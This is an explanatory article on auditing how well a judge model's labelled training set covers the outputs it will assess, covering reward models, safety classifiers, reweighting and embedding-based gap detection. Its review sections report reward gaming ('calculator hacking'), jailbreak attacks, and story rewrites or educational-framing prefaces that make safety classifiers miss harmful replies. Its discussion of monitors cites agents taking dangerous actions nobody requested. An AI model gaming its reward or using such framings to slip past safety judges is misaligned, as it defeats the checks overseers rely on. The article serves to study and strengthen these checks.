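# Auditing the coverage of judge training sets and filling gaps with targeted labelling

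## What coverage means for a judge trained on labelled examples

Developers of AI systems need to know whether outputs are valid, such as whether a proof holds or a program does what the user asked. People can carefully check a few hundred outputs, but a deployed system may produce millions, so many developers train a second model, called a judge, to do the checking. A judge takes a task and an AI output and returns a verdict or a score. The term includes reward models, whose scores steer the training of another model, and trained safety classifiers, which flag harmful text. Developers train a judge on outputs that already have trusted human verdicts, and it may be inaccurate on kinds of output that are rare or absent in that training set. A coverage audit looks for these gaps. In targeted labelling, annotators then label outputs chosen because they fall in a gap or because the judge's confidence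 in its verdict is low.

### Inputs, verdicts and training

Most judges compare two outputs. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2025) defines such a judge as a mapping from a question and two responses to a verdict on which is better, with an optional written explanation. Other judges take one output at a time and return a rating or a valid/invalid verdict.

The judge's input can also include a reference answer or retrieved evidence, which can make a large difference to its accuracy. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) compared judges of factual answers with and without retrieved passages. It reports that on PopQA, a question-answering dataset, the passages raised a small judge's accuracy from 44% to 88%. That gain needed no new labels, so a team should check for missing inputs before concluding that the labelled set is at fault. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge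 For Evaluation*, a practitioner's guide on hamel.dev, advises including in the judge's examples any outside information the human expert used, such as details of the user's account.

Developers train the judge on a labelled set, which is a collection of outputs with trusted human verdicts. Singh and colleagues describe three ways of using it. In supervised fine-tuning, a teacher model writes judgments with explanations, and developers train the judge to imitate those whose verdicts match the trusted ones. Direct preference optimisation also uses the judgments with wrong verdicts, as examples of what to avoid. Reinforcement learning trains the judge directly against the trusted verdicts, without the teacher's explanations.

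Reward models usually learn from pairs in which a person preferred one response to the other. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give the standard loss for one pair:

loss = −log σ(R(preferred) − R(rejected))

Here R is the model's score and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The loss is small when the preferred response scores well above the rejected one, and training minimises the average loss over all labelled pairs. A kind of output that makes up 5% of the pairs supplies 5% of the terms in that average. If a kind is absent, the judge's scores on it depend entirely on how training on other kinds generalises to it.

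### An invented example

This example uses invented numbers. An AI system solves maths problems, writes code and answers questions about documents. Its developers want a judge that classifies each output as valid or invalid. They draw a comparison pool, which is a sample of 10,000 unlabelled outputs from those the judge will have to assess. Their labelled set contains 600 outputs. Annotators marked 200 of these invalid and gave each invalid output one error type.

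| | Maths | Code | Document questions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison pool | 5,000 (50%) | 3,000 (30%) | 2,000 (20%) | 10,000 |
| Labelled set | 420 (70%) | 150 (25%) | 30 (5%) | 600 |
| Invalid: calculation slip | 80 | 30 | 2 | 112 |
| Invalid: unsupported step | 40 | 12 | 3 | 55 |
| Invalid: misread question | 20 | 8 | 1 | 29 |
| Invalid: invented source | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| All invalid | 140 | 50 | 10 | 200 |
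| Cross-validated accuracy | 92% | 85% | 60% | |

For the last row the developers split the labelled set into parts, trained the judge on all parts but one, scored it on the part left out, and repeated this until every part had served as the test. Overall accuracy is then the average of the three task accuracies, weighted by each task's share of the outputs. Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, write the same identity for error rates. With the two sets of weights it gives:

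- on the labelled mix, 0.70 × 92% + 0.25 × 85% + 0.05 × 60% = 88.65%, or about 88.7%
- on the pool's mix, 0.50 × 92% + 0.30 × 85% + 0.20 × 60% = 83.5%

The judge is the same in both lines. The developers would expect 1,135 wrong verdicts on 10,000 outputs based on the first figure and 1,650 based on the second, including 800 on document questions.

Even the 83.5% is uncertain. The 60% accuracy on document questions comes from 18 correct verdicts out of 30, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 42% to 75%. That range alone could put the pool figure between 80% and 87%. (A judge that called every document answer valid would score 67%, since a third of them are invalid.) Reweighting by task also assumes that the 30 labelled document answers resemble the 2,000 in the pool. Checking this requires a random audit sample that is labelled and kept out of training.

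### Coverage, representativeness, size and label accuracy

Coverage is the share of the comparison pool, or of the defined categories, that has enough labelled examples of its kind. Representativeness is how closely the proportions of the labelled set match those of the pool. People often use "representative" for both, but Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard (2022) separate them in *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems*. Of 108 papers that introduced datasets at one 2021 machine-learning conference track, they found that 66 appealed to coverage and 15 to a sample that mirrors its population in miniature. Their strong version of coverage requires at least one observation from every relevant part of the population. A judge is unlikely to learn much from one example, so an audit needs a higher threshold, which someone has to choose.

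Suppose the developers require 100 labelled outputs per task, an arbitrary figure. Only maths and code have that many, so coverage is 80% of the pool. Labelling 70 more document answers would raise coverage to 100%, although documents would still be only 15% of the labelled set against 20% of the pool. Conversely, if the developers replaced their 600 labelled outputs with 600 drawn at random from a large body of traffic, the proportions would be close to right, but about 55% of such draws would contain no example of a failure that occurs once in a thousand outputs.

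Real failures can be rarer than that. One example is calculator hacking, OpenAI's name for a way of gaming the training reward. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, reports that OpenAI put its rate in GPT-5.4's production traffic at 35.2 per 100,000 turns. At that rate, a random sample of 600 would contain about 0.2 cases on average. To collect 100 cases by random sampling, annotators would have to read about 284,000 outputs.

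How far should a labelled set over-represent something rare? Rolf and colleagues model the error on a group g as

error ≈ σ²·n_g^(−p) + τ²·n^(−q) + δ

where n_g is the number of training examples from the group and n is the total. The first term falls only with the group's own examples, the second falls with examples of any kind, and δ is error that no quantity of data removes. The constants σ, τ and δ can differ by group. If the groups share the exponents p and q, the allocation that minimises average error over the population gives each group a share proportional to (γσ²)^(1/(p+1)), γ being its share of the population. Take two groups with equal σ, one of them 1% of traffic, and let p = 1. The small group should then get about 9% of the labels: 55 of 600, where proportional sampling would give it 6.

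That result depends heavily on p. At p = 0.5 the share drops to 4.5%, and at p = 0.1 to 1.5%, barely above the group's share of traffic. Rolf and colleagues fitted exponents from about 0.02 to 0.54 on five datasets (images, book reviews and records about people, none of them judge data), and they warn that the fits are unstable. So if average accuracy is all that matters, the case for heavy over-representation is weaker than the p = 1 calculation suggests. The case is stronger when a missed failure does more harm than an ordinary wrong verdict, as it usually does for a safety classifier.

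The same formula distinguishes coverage from size. Ten times as many labels in the same proportions would give the invented judge 300 document examples, which would probably help, and 4,200 maths examples, most of which it may not need. Published labelled sets are often far larger than 600 examples. In *VERA* (2026), the starting set for a two-verdict auditing judge has about 65,000 human-verified examples. Without a breakdown by kind, we can't tell from that number whether the set includes a particular failure.

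There is also evidence that a group's own examples sometimes make no difference to accuracy on that group. Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, fine-tuned classifiers on eleven versions of a training set, holding its size fixed while varying one group's share from 0% to 100%. They did this for many groupings in four datasets, one of them a set of online comments labelled for toxicity. A skin-lesion classifier was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source if it had no fine-tuning images from that source, but a chest X-ray classifier did equally well on older patients whether or not its fine-tuning data included any. They suggest that a group needs its own examples when the pre-trained model represents it differently from the other groups, and they prove a version of this for the case where only the last layer of the network changes. The starting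 models had already trained on a random part of each dataset, so even at a 0% share a model could have trained on examples of the group earlier. The null results are therefore weaker evidence about kinds of output that are entirely new to a judge. Still, the number of examples needed will differ from category to category, and a low count is a reason to measure accuracy in that category before paying for labels.

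A training set can include every kind of output in the right proportions and still have wrong labels. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) points out that judges fine-tuned on human evaluations inherit the biases and inconsistencies of the labellers. A label can also measure something other than what its name suggests. For a judge of whether text reads as AI-generated, *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* (2026) used the majority vote of five language models as the label, although the source data recorded whether a person or a model had written each response. Adding more examples labelled this way would increase nominal coverage but also reproduce any errors the five models share.

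### Drawing the comparison pool

Every coverage figure is relative to a pool, so the rules for sampling that pool need as much care as the measurement. The first rule to set is the time window, because usage changes quickly. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) estimate in *How People Use ChatGPT* that work-related messages fell from 47% of consumer traffic in June 2024 to 27% in June 2025, while daily volume grew almost sixfold. A pool drawn evenly across those twelve months would match neither the earlier mix nor the later one. Williams and colleagues note that recent data track the current mix better, whereas a long window captures more variety and evens out seasonal changes. For a judge about to go into service, the recent window seems the better default, with older outputs added to help find rare kinds.

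The pool should also draw on every source whose outputs the judge will assess. Singh and colleagues split a judge's input into a distribution of questions and a distribution of responses, which can shift independently. Users may bring new questions to an old model, or a new model may answer old questions differently. A sampler therefore needs to record the product, task and model version for each output. The sampling unit also matters because it affects how much weight long conversations get. Chatterji and colleagues picked conversations at random and then one message from each, which gives long and short conversations equal weight. Williams and colleagues picked user turns, which gives long conversations more weight. Sampling by turn is the right choice if the judge will assess every turn.

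Filters are harder to notice because what they remove leaves no trace in the pool. Williams and colleagues drew about 1.3 million conversations from four ChatGPT deployments between August 2025 and March 2026. They left out business and API traffic, temporary chats and any conversation with a file attached, and they say their estimates apply best to what remained. Excluding conversations with attachments would be serious for the invented judge, because it would remove many of the document questions, the task with the fewest labels. Chatterji and colleagues excluded deleted conversations and banned accounts, among others. Leaving out banned accounts is sensible in a study of ordinary use but would be a problem for a safety classifier, which has to handle the kind of traffic that gets accounts banned.

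Statisticians use the term "selective labels" for a related problem, in which an earlier decision determines which outcomes anyone can observe. The standard example is bail. Risk-assessment tools are supposed to predict whether a defendant will fail to appear in court, but *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains that a court cannot learn whether a defendant it detained before trial would have done so. The same problem occurs in medicine when only some patients receive the definitive test. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) cites work in which evaluating a model on those patients alone substantially biased the estimate of its performance. An existing safety filter creates this problem in a pool drawn from delivered replies. The pool contains none of the blocked outputs, so a replacement judge that must assess raw outputs will first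 receive them in deployment. Developers can avoid this by logging outputs before they reach the filter, or by keeping a random share of what it blocks.

An update to the assessed model makes the pool out of date. The new model has no production outputs before release, but developers can approximate them. Williams and colleagues take recent conversations, cut each one off after a user message and generate the next reply with the new model. They found the old conversations a fairly good stand-in for new ones. For GPT-5.4, they estimate that using old conversations would have put the forecast rate of any tracked misbehaviour off by a factor of about 2.5 at most if the replay had reproduced the production environment perfectly. The replay was imperfect, and the forecast rate of calculator hacking was 1.7 per 100,000 turns, while the rate later measured was 35.2. Regenerated outputs are therefore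 least trustworthy where replies depend on tools and outside state.

A team without its own logs can try the same procedure on public conversations. OpenAI tested this with WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and Williams and colleagues found the predictions weaker but still informative. Another fallback, suggested on hamel.dev, is to have a language model write user requests for each combination of feature, scenario and type of user, and to run them through the real system. The designers choose the proportions in such a pool, so it can reveal missing kinds of example but cannot support a claim about representativeness.

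The pool of replies that a judge assesses changes fastest when developers train the assessed model against that judge. Ackermann and colleagues analyse the usual sequence, in which people label pairs of replies from an initial model, a reward model learns from those pairs, and reinforcement learning then trains the initial model to produce replies that score highly. The replies become less like the ones people labelled, and the scores keep rising while quality as people see it stalls or falls. Labelling more replies from the initial model does not fix this. A reward model generally cannot reproduce human preferences exactly, so the version that best fits the old replies differs from the one that best fits the new replies, and even unlimited old data only brings the reward model closer to the version that fits the old replies.

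Their remedy reweights each labelled pair by how much more probable the two replies are under the current model than under the initial one, which requires no new labels. However, the weights can become so uneven that the estimate depends on only a few pairs. They also mention sampling new replies from the current model and having people compare them, but set this aside as slow and costly. For a coverage audit, sampling new replies is inexpensive because the comparison pool needs no labels, so developers can redraw the pool at each stage of training.

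## How judges perform on outputs unlike their training examples

Missing coverage is only one reason a judge may score worse on new outputs. The outputs may also be harder for any judge, the judge's instructions may be poorly worded, or the annotators who checked it may have used a different definition of validity. The most direct test for missing coverage is to train a second judge on examples of the new kind and score both judges on the same outputs. Few studies do this. Most show that judges fail on some kind of output but do not establish whether more labels would help.

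### New generators and new questions

Singh and colleagues ran this test for judges assessing newer models. They took questions from DeepScaleR, a set of about 40,000 olympiad-style maths problems, and MMLU-Pro, a set of about 12,000 multiple-choice questions in 14 subject areas. Both datasets include correct answers, so the verdicts needed no annotators. Nine generator models answered each question 20 times. The four weak generators got 17–26% of their DeepScaleR attempts right, and the five strong ones, which were generally newer or larger, got 42–50%.

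Each test item pairs a correct response with an incorrect one from the same generator, so the judge can't use differences in style between generators to pick the correct one. The judge earns a point only if it picks the correct response in both orders of presentation, so guessing at random, independently in each order, would score 25%. Singh and colleagues trained judges from three base models (Llama-3.1-8B, Ministral-8B and Mistral-24B) on either weak or strong responses to the same questions. They used supervised fine-tuning, direct preference optimisation (DPO) or a combination of the two. The MMLU-Pro results cover only Ministral-8B and Mistral-24B.

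Write Acc_strong(J_weak) for the accuracy on strong responses of a judge trained on weak ones. Four of the study's measures are:

- FutureProof = Acc_strong(J_weak) − Acc_weak(J_weak)
- RefreshAdvantage = Acc_strong(J_strong) − Acc_strong(J_weak)
- BackCompatibility = Acc_weak(J_strong) − Acc_weak(J_weak)
- QuestionGen = accuracy on unseen questions − accuracy on questions from training, with new responses from the same group of generators in both cases

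The ranges below, in percentage points, come from the study's raw accuracies and span every judge and recipe.

| | DeepScaleR | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| FutureProof | −6.2 to −0.9 | −1.8 to −0.1 |
| The same difference for untrained base models | −4.7 to −2.7 | −1.4 to −1.3 |
| RefreshAdvantage | +0.3 to +7.6 | +1.3 to +4.4 |
| BackCompatibility | −3.3 to +2.1 | −0.2 to +1.4 |
| QuestionGen | −10.2 to +0.6 | −4.5 to −1.1 |

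FutureProof is negative for every judge, and Singh and colleagues conclude that judges trained on older responses struggle with newer ones. However, the base models lose about as much without any judge training. On DeepScaleR the average drop is 3.5 points for the base models and 3.6 for the trained judges. Strong generators' responses seem to be harder to judge whatever the judge has trained on, so FutureProof alone is weak evidence of a coverage gap. (The base models score only 28–41% on these items, not far above coin flips, which may make their drop look smaller than it would otherwise be.)

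RefreshAdvantage is better evidence because the test items stay the same and only the training responses change. It is positive in all 15 comparisons, averaging 4.1 points on DeepScaleR and 2.7 on MMLU-Pro. Singh and colleagues attribute the largest gain, 7.6 points, to Mistral-24B trained with DPO, but by their raw accuracies that gain belongs to Ministral-8B trained with the combined recipe, and Mistral-24B with DPO gained 4.4. Each test set has 2,500 pairs, so gains of a point or two could be due to chance.

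On DeepScaleR, strong responses don't seem to be better training material for every purpose. Judges trained on strong responses scored an average of 1.1 points lower on weak responses than judges trained on weak ones. The base models found weak responses easier to judge, yet eight of the nine judges trained on strong responses scored lower on weak responses than on strong ones. A match between training and test responses can explain this reversal, but difficulty can't. This is the clearest case of missing coverage among the studies here, though the effect is moderate. On MMLU-Pro, judges trained on strong responses did slightly better even on weak ones, by an average of 0.7 points, so some of the gain there may come from better training material.

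Judges trained on newer responses lost at most 3.3 points of accuracy on older ones. Developers who already have a judge might prefer to train it further instead of starting again. Singh and colleagues tried this on DeepScaleR with DPO and report that the advantage of starting again largely disappeared for Ministral-8B and Mistral-24B. Their raw accuracies don't support this. On strong responses to unseen questions, the two updated judges were still 4.3 and 3.7 points less accurate than judges trained from the base model on strong responses, and hardly more accurate than before the update.

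The largest drops came from new questions. Mistral-24B lost up to 10.2 points on questions that were absent from its training data. These questions were not much harder, since the base models' scores on them and on the training questions differ by less than 2 points. They also came from the same dataset as the training questions, so the labelled set already covered their kind. The judges had probably partly memorised which answers were right. If a labelled set contains several responses to one question, developers should therefore put them all in either the training or the test part. A random split will put the same question in both parts, and the measured accuracy will be too high for new questions.

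### New attacks, models and harm categories

Safety judges have to assess text that attackers have distorted. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) audits four judges: Aegis-Guard, JailJudge, LlamaGuard-3 and the classifier from HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests. The researchers submitted 100 HarmBench requests to four open-weight models, both directly and with four attacks, which are methods for getting a model to comply with a request it would normally refuse. Annotators rated the replies from 1 (explicit refusal) to 5 (full compliance) and counted ratings of 3 and above as harmful.

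On a subset of 2,746 replies, balanced between harmful and harmless for each attack and model, the judges were often close to chance. For direct requests, the HarmBench classifier's accuracy was as low as 45% on replies from Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 58% on replies from Gemma-27B. Changing the threshold at which a judge flags a reply would not have helped much. For JailJudge on Llama-3.1-8B, the probability that a harmful reply scored higher than a harmless one was between 0.48 and 0.64, depending on the attack (0.5 is chance). Accuracy also varied by category of harm. The effect of an attack depended on the model, so a team that has tested its judge on an attack and a model separately still doesn't know how it performs on the two together.

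Several of the audit's figures conflict. It reports 6,642 human labels in the abstract but 6,442 in the list of contributions. The first is probably right, because the two batches of labels (2,370 and 4,272) add up to it. The audit also gives 1,437 harmful replies as 78% of the total and 5,205 harmless ones as 22%. These counts add up to 6,642, of which 1,437 is 21.6%, so the percentages appear to be swapped. Average judge accuracy over all requests is 57% in one place and 53% in another. Neither accuracy figure changes the conclusion, but the percentages of harmful and harmless replies are safer to recalculate from the counts than to reuse.

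The "coin flip" result also comes from a particular sample. Annotators saw only replies that another judge, StrongREJECT, had flagged as harmful, so the audit provides little evidence about harms that judges miss. The sample also omits the plain refusals that StrongREJECT cleared, and includes only harmless replies that it had wrongly flagged. Accuracy on ordinary traffic could therefore be much higher.

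Gaps in the training data could explain why the judges' performance differs between attacks, models and harm categories. The four judges also tended to fail on the same replies. Three of them were each right on 51–59% of replies overall, but on only 17–30% of the replies that the other three judges all got wrong. The judges may share a gap in their training data, but they may also share a definition of harm that differs from the annotators'. The annotators counted a reply as harmful if it tried to comply, even when its instructions would not have worked. A judge that requires usable instructions would label such a reply harmless, which is correct by its own definition but wrong by the annotators'. *A Coin Flip for Safety* includes no retraining experiment that could distinguish between these explanations.

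Best-of-N sampling also produces false alarms because it makes so many attempts. The attack submits slightly altered versions of a request, up to 10,000 in this audit, and keeps a reply that a judge rates as harmful. A judge that wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless replies would flag about ten in 10,000. More labels could lower that rate, but the attack's measured success would still depend heavily on the number of attempts. In one comparison, best-of-N had the highest success rate before the researchers corrected for false alarms and the lowest afterwards.

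### New styles

Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, tested whether judges respond to style when the harmfulness of a reply stays the same. They took 50 harmful and 50 safe replies and had a language model rewrite each one as bullet points, as a news report and as a story. Fresh human labels on the rewritten replies agreed with the original labels in at least 99% of cases for every style. The story versions caused the most trouble:

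| | Missed harms, original | Missed harms, story | False alarms, original | False alarms, story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 6 of 50 | 18 of 50 | 11 of 50 | 7 of 50 |
| ShieldGemma | 25 of 50 | 35 of 50 | 5 of 50 | 2 of 50 |
| WildGuard | 1 of 50 | 6 of 50 | 6 of 50 | 3 of 50 |
| LLaMA Guard 3 | 2 of 50 | 1 of 50 | 6 of 50 | 9 of 50 |

The HarmBench classifier's rate of missed harms rose by 0.24, or 12 replies. Eiras and colleagues put WildGuard's rise at 0.12 in their text, but their table gives 0.10, or five replies. With so few replies, only the larger changes are convincing. The HarmBench classifier, ShieldGemma and WildGuard also raised fewer false alarms on stories, so the style seems to have made them less likely to flag anything. Lowering the threshold for such text might catch some of the missed harms without new labels. Bullet points slightly improved every judge's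 accuracy.

In *Style Over Substance* (September 2026), Zhou, Ye and colleagues controlled content more tightly by leaving each reply unchanged and adding a short fixed text, or wrapper, before or after it. They tested nine wrappers on eight judges, one of which was a simple keyword matcher, using 300 harmful replies and 300 refusals. For each wrapper, they measured the flip rate (the share of initially correct verdicts that changed) and compared it with how often most of the judges changed their verdict when they assessed an identical input again.

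Most of the judges rarely changed their verdicts, but two had specific weaknesses. GPT-4o-mini changed 19.9% of its correct "unsafe" verdicts (58 of 291) when a token refusal preceded the harmful text, compared with 0.5% on identical inputs. Llama Guard 4, a trained safety classifier, changed 12.3% (34 of 277) when a preface presented the text as material for a university course. Another trained safety classifier, gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, changed at most 1.2%, less than the 1.5% it changed on identical inputs. Wrappers that altered only the tone, without adding a claim such as the university course, flipped 2.1% of GPT-4o-mini's correct verdicts and 1.7% of Llama Guard 4's. People checked 100 replies with flipped verdicts and confirmed that 90 of the flips were judge errors.

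The two studies are compatible. Zhou and colleagues did not test the judges that missed more harms in story form (the HarmBench classifier, ShieldGemma and WildGuard). Rewriting a whole reply is also a larger change than adding a sentence or two to it. Their results show that sensitivity to style differs a great deal between judges, but not that the weaknesses found in 2025 are gone.

GPT-4o-mini's weakness came mostly from its instructions. When Zhou and colleagues gave it a shorter grading prompt that told it to ignore tone, disclaimers and framing, the flip rate for the token refusal fell from 19.9% to 1.7% without any new labels. Llama Guard 4 is more likely to have a coverage gap. Zhou and colleagues ran it without a grading prompt, and it repeated nearly all of its errors when they scored the wrapped replies again. Its errors on the university-course wrapper also varied by topic, at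 35% for privacy, 33% for disinformation and none for malware and hacking. Labelled examples of disinformation with an educational preface might correct this, but confirming it would require a retraining experiment.

### New tasks

In 2024 Huang and colleagues argued that fine-tuning turns a judge into a classifier for its training task, accurate on similar data but not good at generalising beyond it. Later work supports part of this claim. In *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?*, Martin and Roger (2026) fine-tuned models to answer a yes/no classification question with a single token. They then tested the models on ControlArena, a collection of transcripts in which an AI agent does a coding task and sometimes also takes a dangerous action that nobody requested.

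Training on conversations labelled for cyber harm produced 75% of the improvement that training on ControlArena transcripts did. The other two datasets tested, which covered chemical harm and film reviews, were less similar to ControlArena and transferred less well. Adding cyber examples to the ControlArena examples continued to improve accuracy even when the cyber examples outnumbered them 14 to 1. A judge may therefore be more accurate than expected on a task with few labels if its training set has many labelled examples of a related task. In the invented example from the previous section, the 420 labelled maths outputs might help the judge with code, but they might help less with document questions, where it has to compare an answer with a source.

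Martin and Roger also found two ways in which training on a single task made models worse at following a new prompt. A model trained to detect cyber harm began to flag chemical harm and misinformation, although its prompt asked only about cyber attacks. A model trained to classify harm was asked whether the user in similar conversations was French. It had answered correctly before training, but afterwards it answered "yes" to the kinds of harmful conversation it had learned to flag.

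In the French example, the conversations closely resembled the training data, so an audit that compared only the outputs would find no gap. If a judge has to apply several criteria, developers need to count labelled examples by criterion as well as by kind of output. Developers may not need more verdicts to fix such failures. When Martin and Roger trained the models on general instruction-following data after the classification data, both failures largely went away and accuracy on the original task fell only slightly. Most of their experiments used one family of models, Qwen3, so the 75% figure may not carry over to other judges.

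### Shortcuts in the labels

A judge can also learn a pattern that predicts the labels in its training set but has nothing to do with whether an output is valid. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, found an extreme case. The judge had to read the log of a failed agent run and name the step where the error occurred. They used 311 runs of ALFAgent, an agent that plays text games, from the Who&When Pro benchmark. The benchmark's creators had inserted an error into each run by adding an instruction to the agent's prompt at one step. The later steps contain no written reasoning, so in 310 of the 311 runs the last step with reasoning is the correct answer.

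Xu and Gao fine-tuned two small models on these labels, with two training runs for each. On tasks held out from training, the resulting judges were right 99.7–100% of the time, while GPT-4.1 without fine-tuning scored 58.8%. Xu and Gao then filled the empty steps after each error with plausible reasoning written by another model, leaving the error in place. The judges based on the smaller model lost 98 and 99 points, and those based on the larger model lost 31 and 36. Judges without fine-tuning lost at most 9 points, so the added text accounts for only a small part of the drop.

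Cross-validation could not reveal this problem because almost every run, including those held out for testing, contained the same pattern. Counts by task and error type would also look normal. The labelled set lacks runs in which the agent goes on reasoning after its mistake. Labelling more runs made in the same way would almost never supply them, because the gap comes from how the benchmark's creators inserted the errors. Developers who suspect a shortcut can, as Xu and Gao did, change the suspected cue in existing examples, keep the correct verdict the same and check whether accuracy falls. The edited examples need no new verdicts, only a check that the original ones are still correct.

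Inserted errors are useful for filling gaps because their location is known in advance, but they may differ from the errors systems make on their own. On AFTraj, a benchmark with both kinds, a simple classifier that reads the words of one turn at a time located 65.7% of inserted errors but only 20.0% of natural ones. GPT-4.1 located 48.1% of inserted errors and 54.5% of natural ones. Part of the classifier's gap may come from subject matter, since every coding failure in the test set was inserted. On agentic tasks alone, the gap was 12.5 points instead of 45.7, and its confidence interval included zero. Developers who add inserted errors to a labelled set should mark them so that they can measure the judge's accuracy on natural errors separately.

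## Comparing labelled examples and current outputs in embedding space

Researchers found most of the failures above by testing a kind of output they already suspected. Developers can use embeddings to search for kinds that nobody has thought to name. An embedding model turns each text into a vector, often of several hundred or a few thousand numbers, and places texts it treats as similar close together. Developers embed the labelled set and the comparison pool with the same model, then look for pool outputs with no labelled example nearby. They can do this without new verdicts, but they need new verdicts to find out whether the judge fails on those outputs.

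The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors. It equals 1 when they point in the same direction. Cosine distance is 1 minus the similarity.

### What to embed and which model to use

Developers can embed the task, the output or both. *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (2026) embeds only the question, because it relates a question's content to whether a model finishes its answer and gets it right. Embedding only the question helps find new kinds of request, but it would miss a new model answering old questions, which is the change Singh and colleagues studied. If developers embed only the output, "yes" or "42" gets the same vector whatever the question was.

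If the task and output are joined and embedded as one text, a long task can outweigh a short answer in the resulting vector. Embedding models also have a length limit. *Focus On Facts* (Adeola, 2026) fine-tunes a model that accepts 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words) and drops the rest. If a question about a document starts with the document, the answer may fall beyond the limit. It's safer to embed the task and output separately and run each comparison below on both sets of vectors.

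Another option is to embed a description of the output. In *Testing the Validity of Embedding-Based Similarity and Clustering for Handwritten Physics Solutions*, Tauschhuber and Kortemeyer (2026) had GPT-5.4 turn exam pages into five kinds of text, including a verbatim transcription and an account of what the student had done that did not judge it. A description can bring out qualities that a direct embedding mostly leaves out. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) compared one recent embedding model's similarity scores with other properties of 500 pairs of responses. The scores correlated at 0.63 to 0.65 with measures of shared content and wording, but at only 0.14 with the use of lists, 0.08 with length and −0.02 with the use of headers. Counting words, lists and headers directly is therefore a better way to check for a suspected change in length or layout.

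The choice of embedding model also matters, and public rankings are a weak guide to it. In *No Free Lunch in Active Learning*, Rauch, Wirth and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on ten text-classification tasks, training a linear classifier on the vectors. The best method of choosing examples to label depended on both the embedding model and the task. A general-purpose model may be a poor choice for some subject matter. *Evaluating NLP Embedding Models for Handling Science-Specific Symbolic Expressions in Student Texts* (2025) found that some models were poor at distinguishing correct verbal translations of formulas from incorrect ones.

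Developers can compare candidate embedding models on their own labelled set. For each labelled output, they find the nearest labelled output that answers a different question and check whether the two have the same verdict. In the invented example from the first section, a third of the outputs in every task are invalid, so two outputs picked at random from the same task would have the same verdict 56% of the time (2/3 × 2/3 + 1/3 × 1/3). A model whose neighbours agree no more often than this may still group outputs by topic, but its distances contain little information about validity.

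Before embedding any text, developers should remove differences caused by how it was stored. Adeola's source texts included abstracts with line breaks from PDF files, and the language model that rewrote them often removed the breaks. Adeola normalised all the text so that the embedding model couldn't use the breaks as a shortcut. A labelled set exported from an annotation tool and a pool taken from production logs could easily differ in the same way.

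### Training a classifier to tell the two sets apart

The quickest overall comparison is a classifier two-sample test, which trains a classifier to predict which set an output came from. Developers take equal numbers of labelled and pool outputs, fit a simple model such as logistic regression to their embeddings, and measure its accuracy on outputs held out from training. An accuracy of about 50% means this classifier did not detect a difference. With 1,200 held-out predictions, random guessing would usually give an accuracy within about 3 points of 50%.

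With equal numbers from each set, the best possible accuracy is

½ + ¼ × Σ |pool share − labelled share|

where the sum runs over all kinds of output. If the two invented sets differ only in their mix of tasks, the sum is 0.20 + 0.05 + 0.15 = 0.40 and the best accuracy is 60%. That sounds mild, although document questions are four times as common in the pool as in the labelled set. Rare gaps barely register at all. A kind of output that makes up 2% of the pool and is absent from the labelled set would raise the best accuracy from 50% to just 51%.

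High accuracy can also mislead, because the classifier may be detecting a difference that does not affect the judge, such as a new date format. Developers should read the pool outputs that the classifier scores as most likely to come from the pool, and use them as a first list of possible gaps.

The probabilities also show how far each kind of output is under-represented. Let c(x) be the classifier's probability that output x came from the pool. By Bayes' rule, the ratio of x's density in the pool to its density in the labelled set is

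w(x) = c(x) / (1 − c(x)) × n_labelled / n_pool

where the n's are the numbers of training outputs from each set. With equal numbers the last factor is 1. For a classifier that has learned only the mix of tasks, the invented example gives:

| | Maths | Code | Document questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of pool | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Share of labelled set | 70% | 25% | 5% |
| Classifier's probability of "pool" | 0.42 | 0.55 | 0.80 |
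| Weight w | 0.71 | 1.2 | 4.0 |
| Labelled outputs × w² | 214 | 216 | 480 |

Weighting each labelled output by w makes the labelled set match the pool's mix, at a cost in precision. Survey statisticians measure this cost with the effective sample size:

(Σw)² / Σw² = 600² / (214 + 216 + 480) ≈ 395

The 600 labels are thus equivalent to about 395 drawn at random from the pool. More than half of the denominator comes from the 30 document answers, each of which represents many others. The formula assumes that the quantity of interest varies equally in every task, but the judge's correctness varies more on document questions, where only 60% of its verdicts are right. If we allow for that, the reweighted estimate of accuracy is about as precise as one from 313 random labels.

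The weights are only as accurate as the classifier's probabilities. They can also be as uneven as those in Ackermann and colleagues' method, since a probability of 0.99 gives a weight of 99. Developers often cap the weights, which reduces the variance but leaves some of the mismatch uncorrected. They should also check that the probabilities match observed frequencies on held-out outputs.

Effective sample size can miss a kind of output that has no labelled examples. If 2% of the pool belongs to such a kind and the two sets otherwise match, every labelled output gets the same weight, 0.98, so the effective sample size is still 600. To find a missing kind, developers need a measure computed for each pool output.

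### Distances from the pool to the labelled set

For each pool output, the basic measure is d(x), its distance to the nearest labelled example. There are three common ways to summarise d(x) over the pool:

- The covering radius is the largest d(x).
- The mean distance is the average d(x).
- δ-coverage is the share of the pool with d(x) no greater than a chosen distance δ.

Labelling one unusual output can greatly reduce the covering radius, even when it barely changes the mean distance. Suppose five pool outputs have distances of 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9 to their nearest labelled example. The covering radius is 0.9, the mean distance is 0.34 and coverage at δ = 0.25 is 60%. If annotators label the most distant output, its distance drops to zero. If it isn't near any of the others, the radius falls to 0.3, the mean falls to 0.16 and coverage rises to 80%. In a pool of 10,000, the same label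 could still cut the radius by two thirds, but it would lower the mean by only 0.00009.

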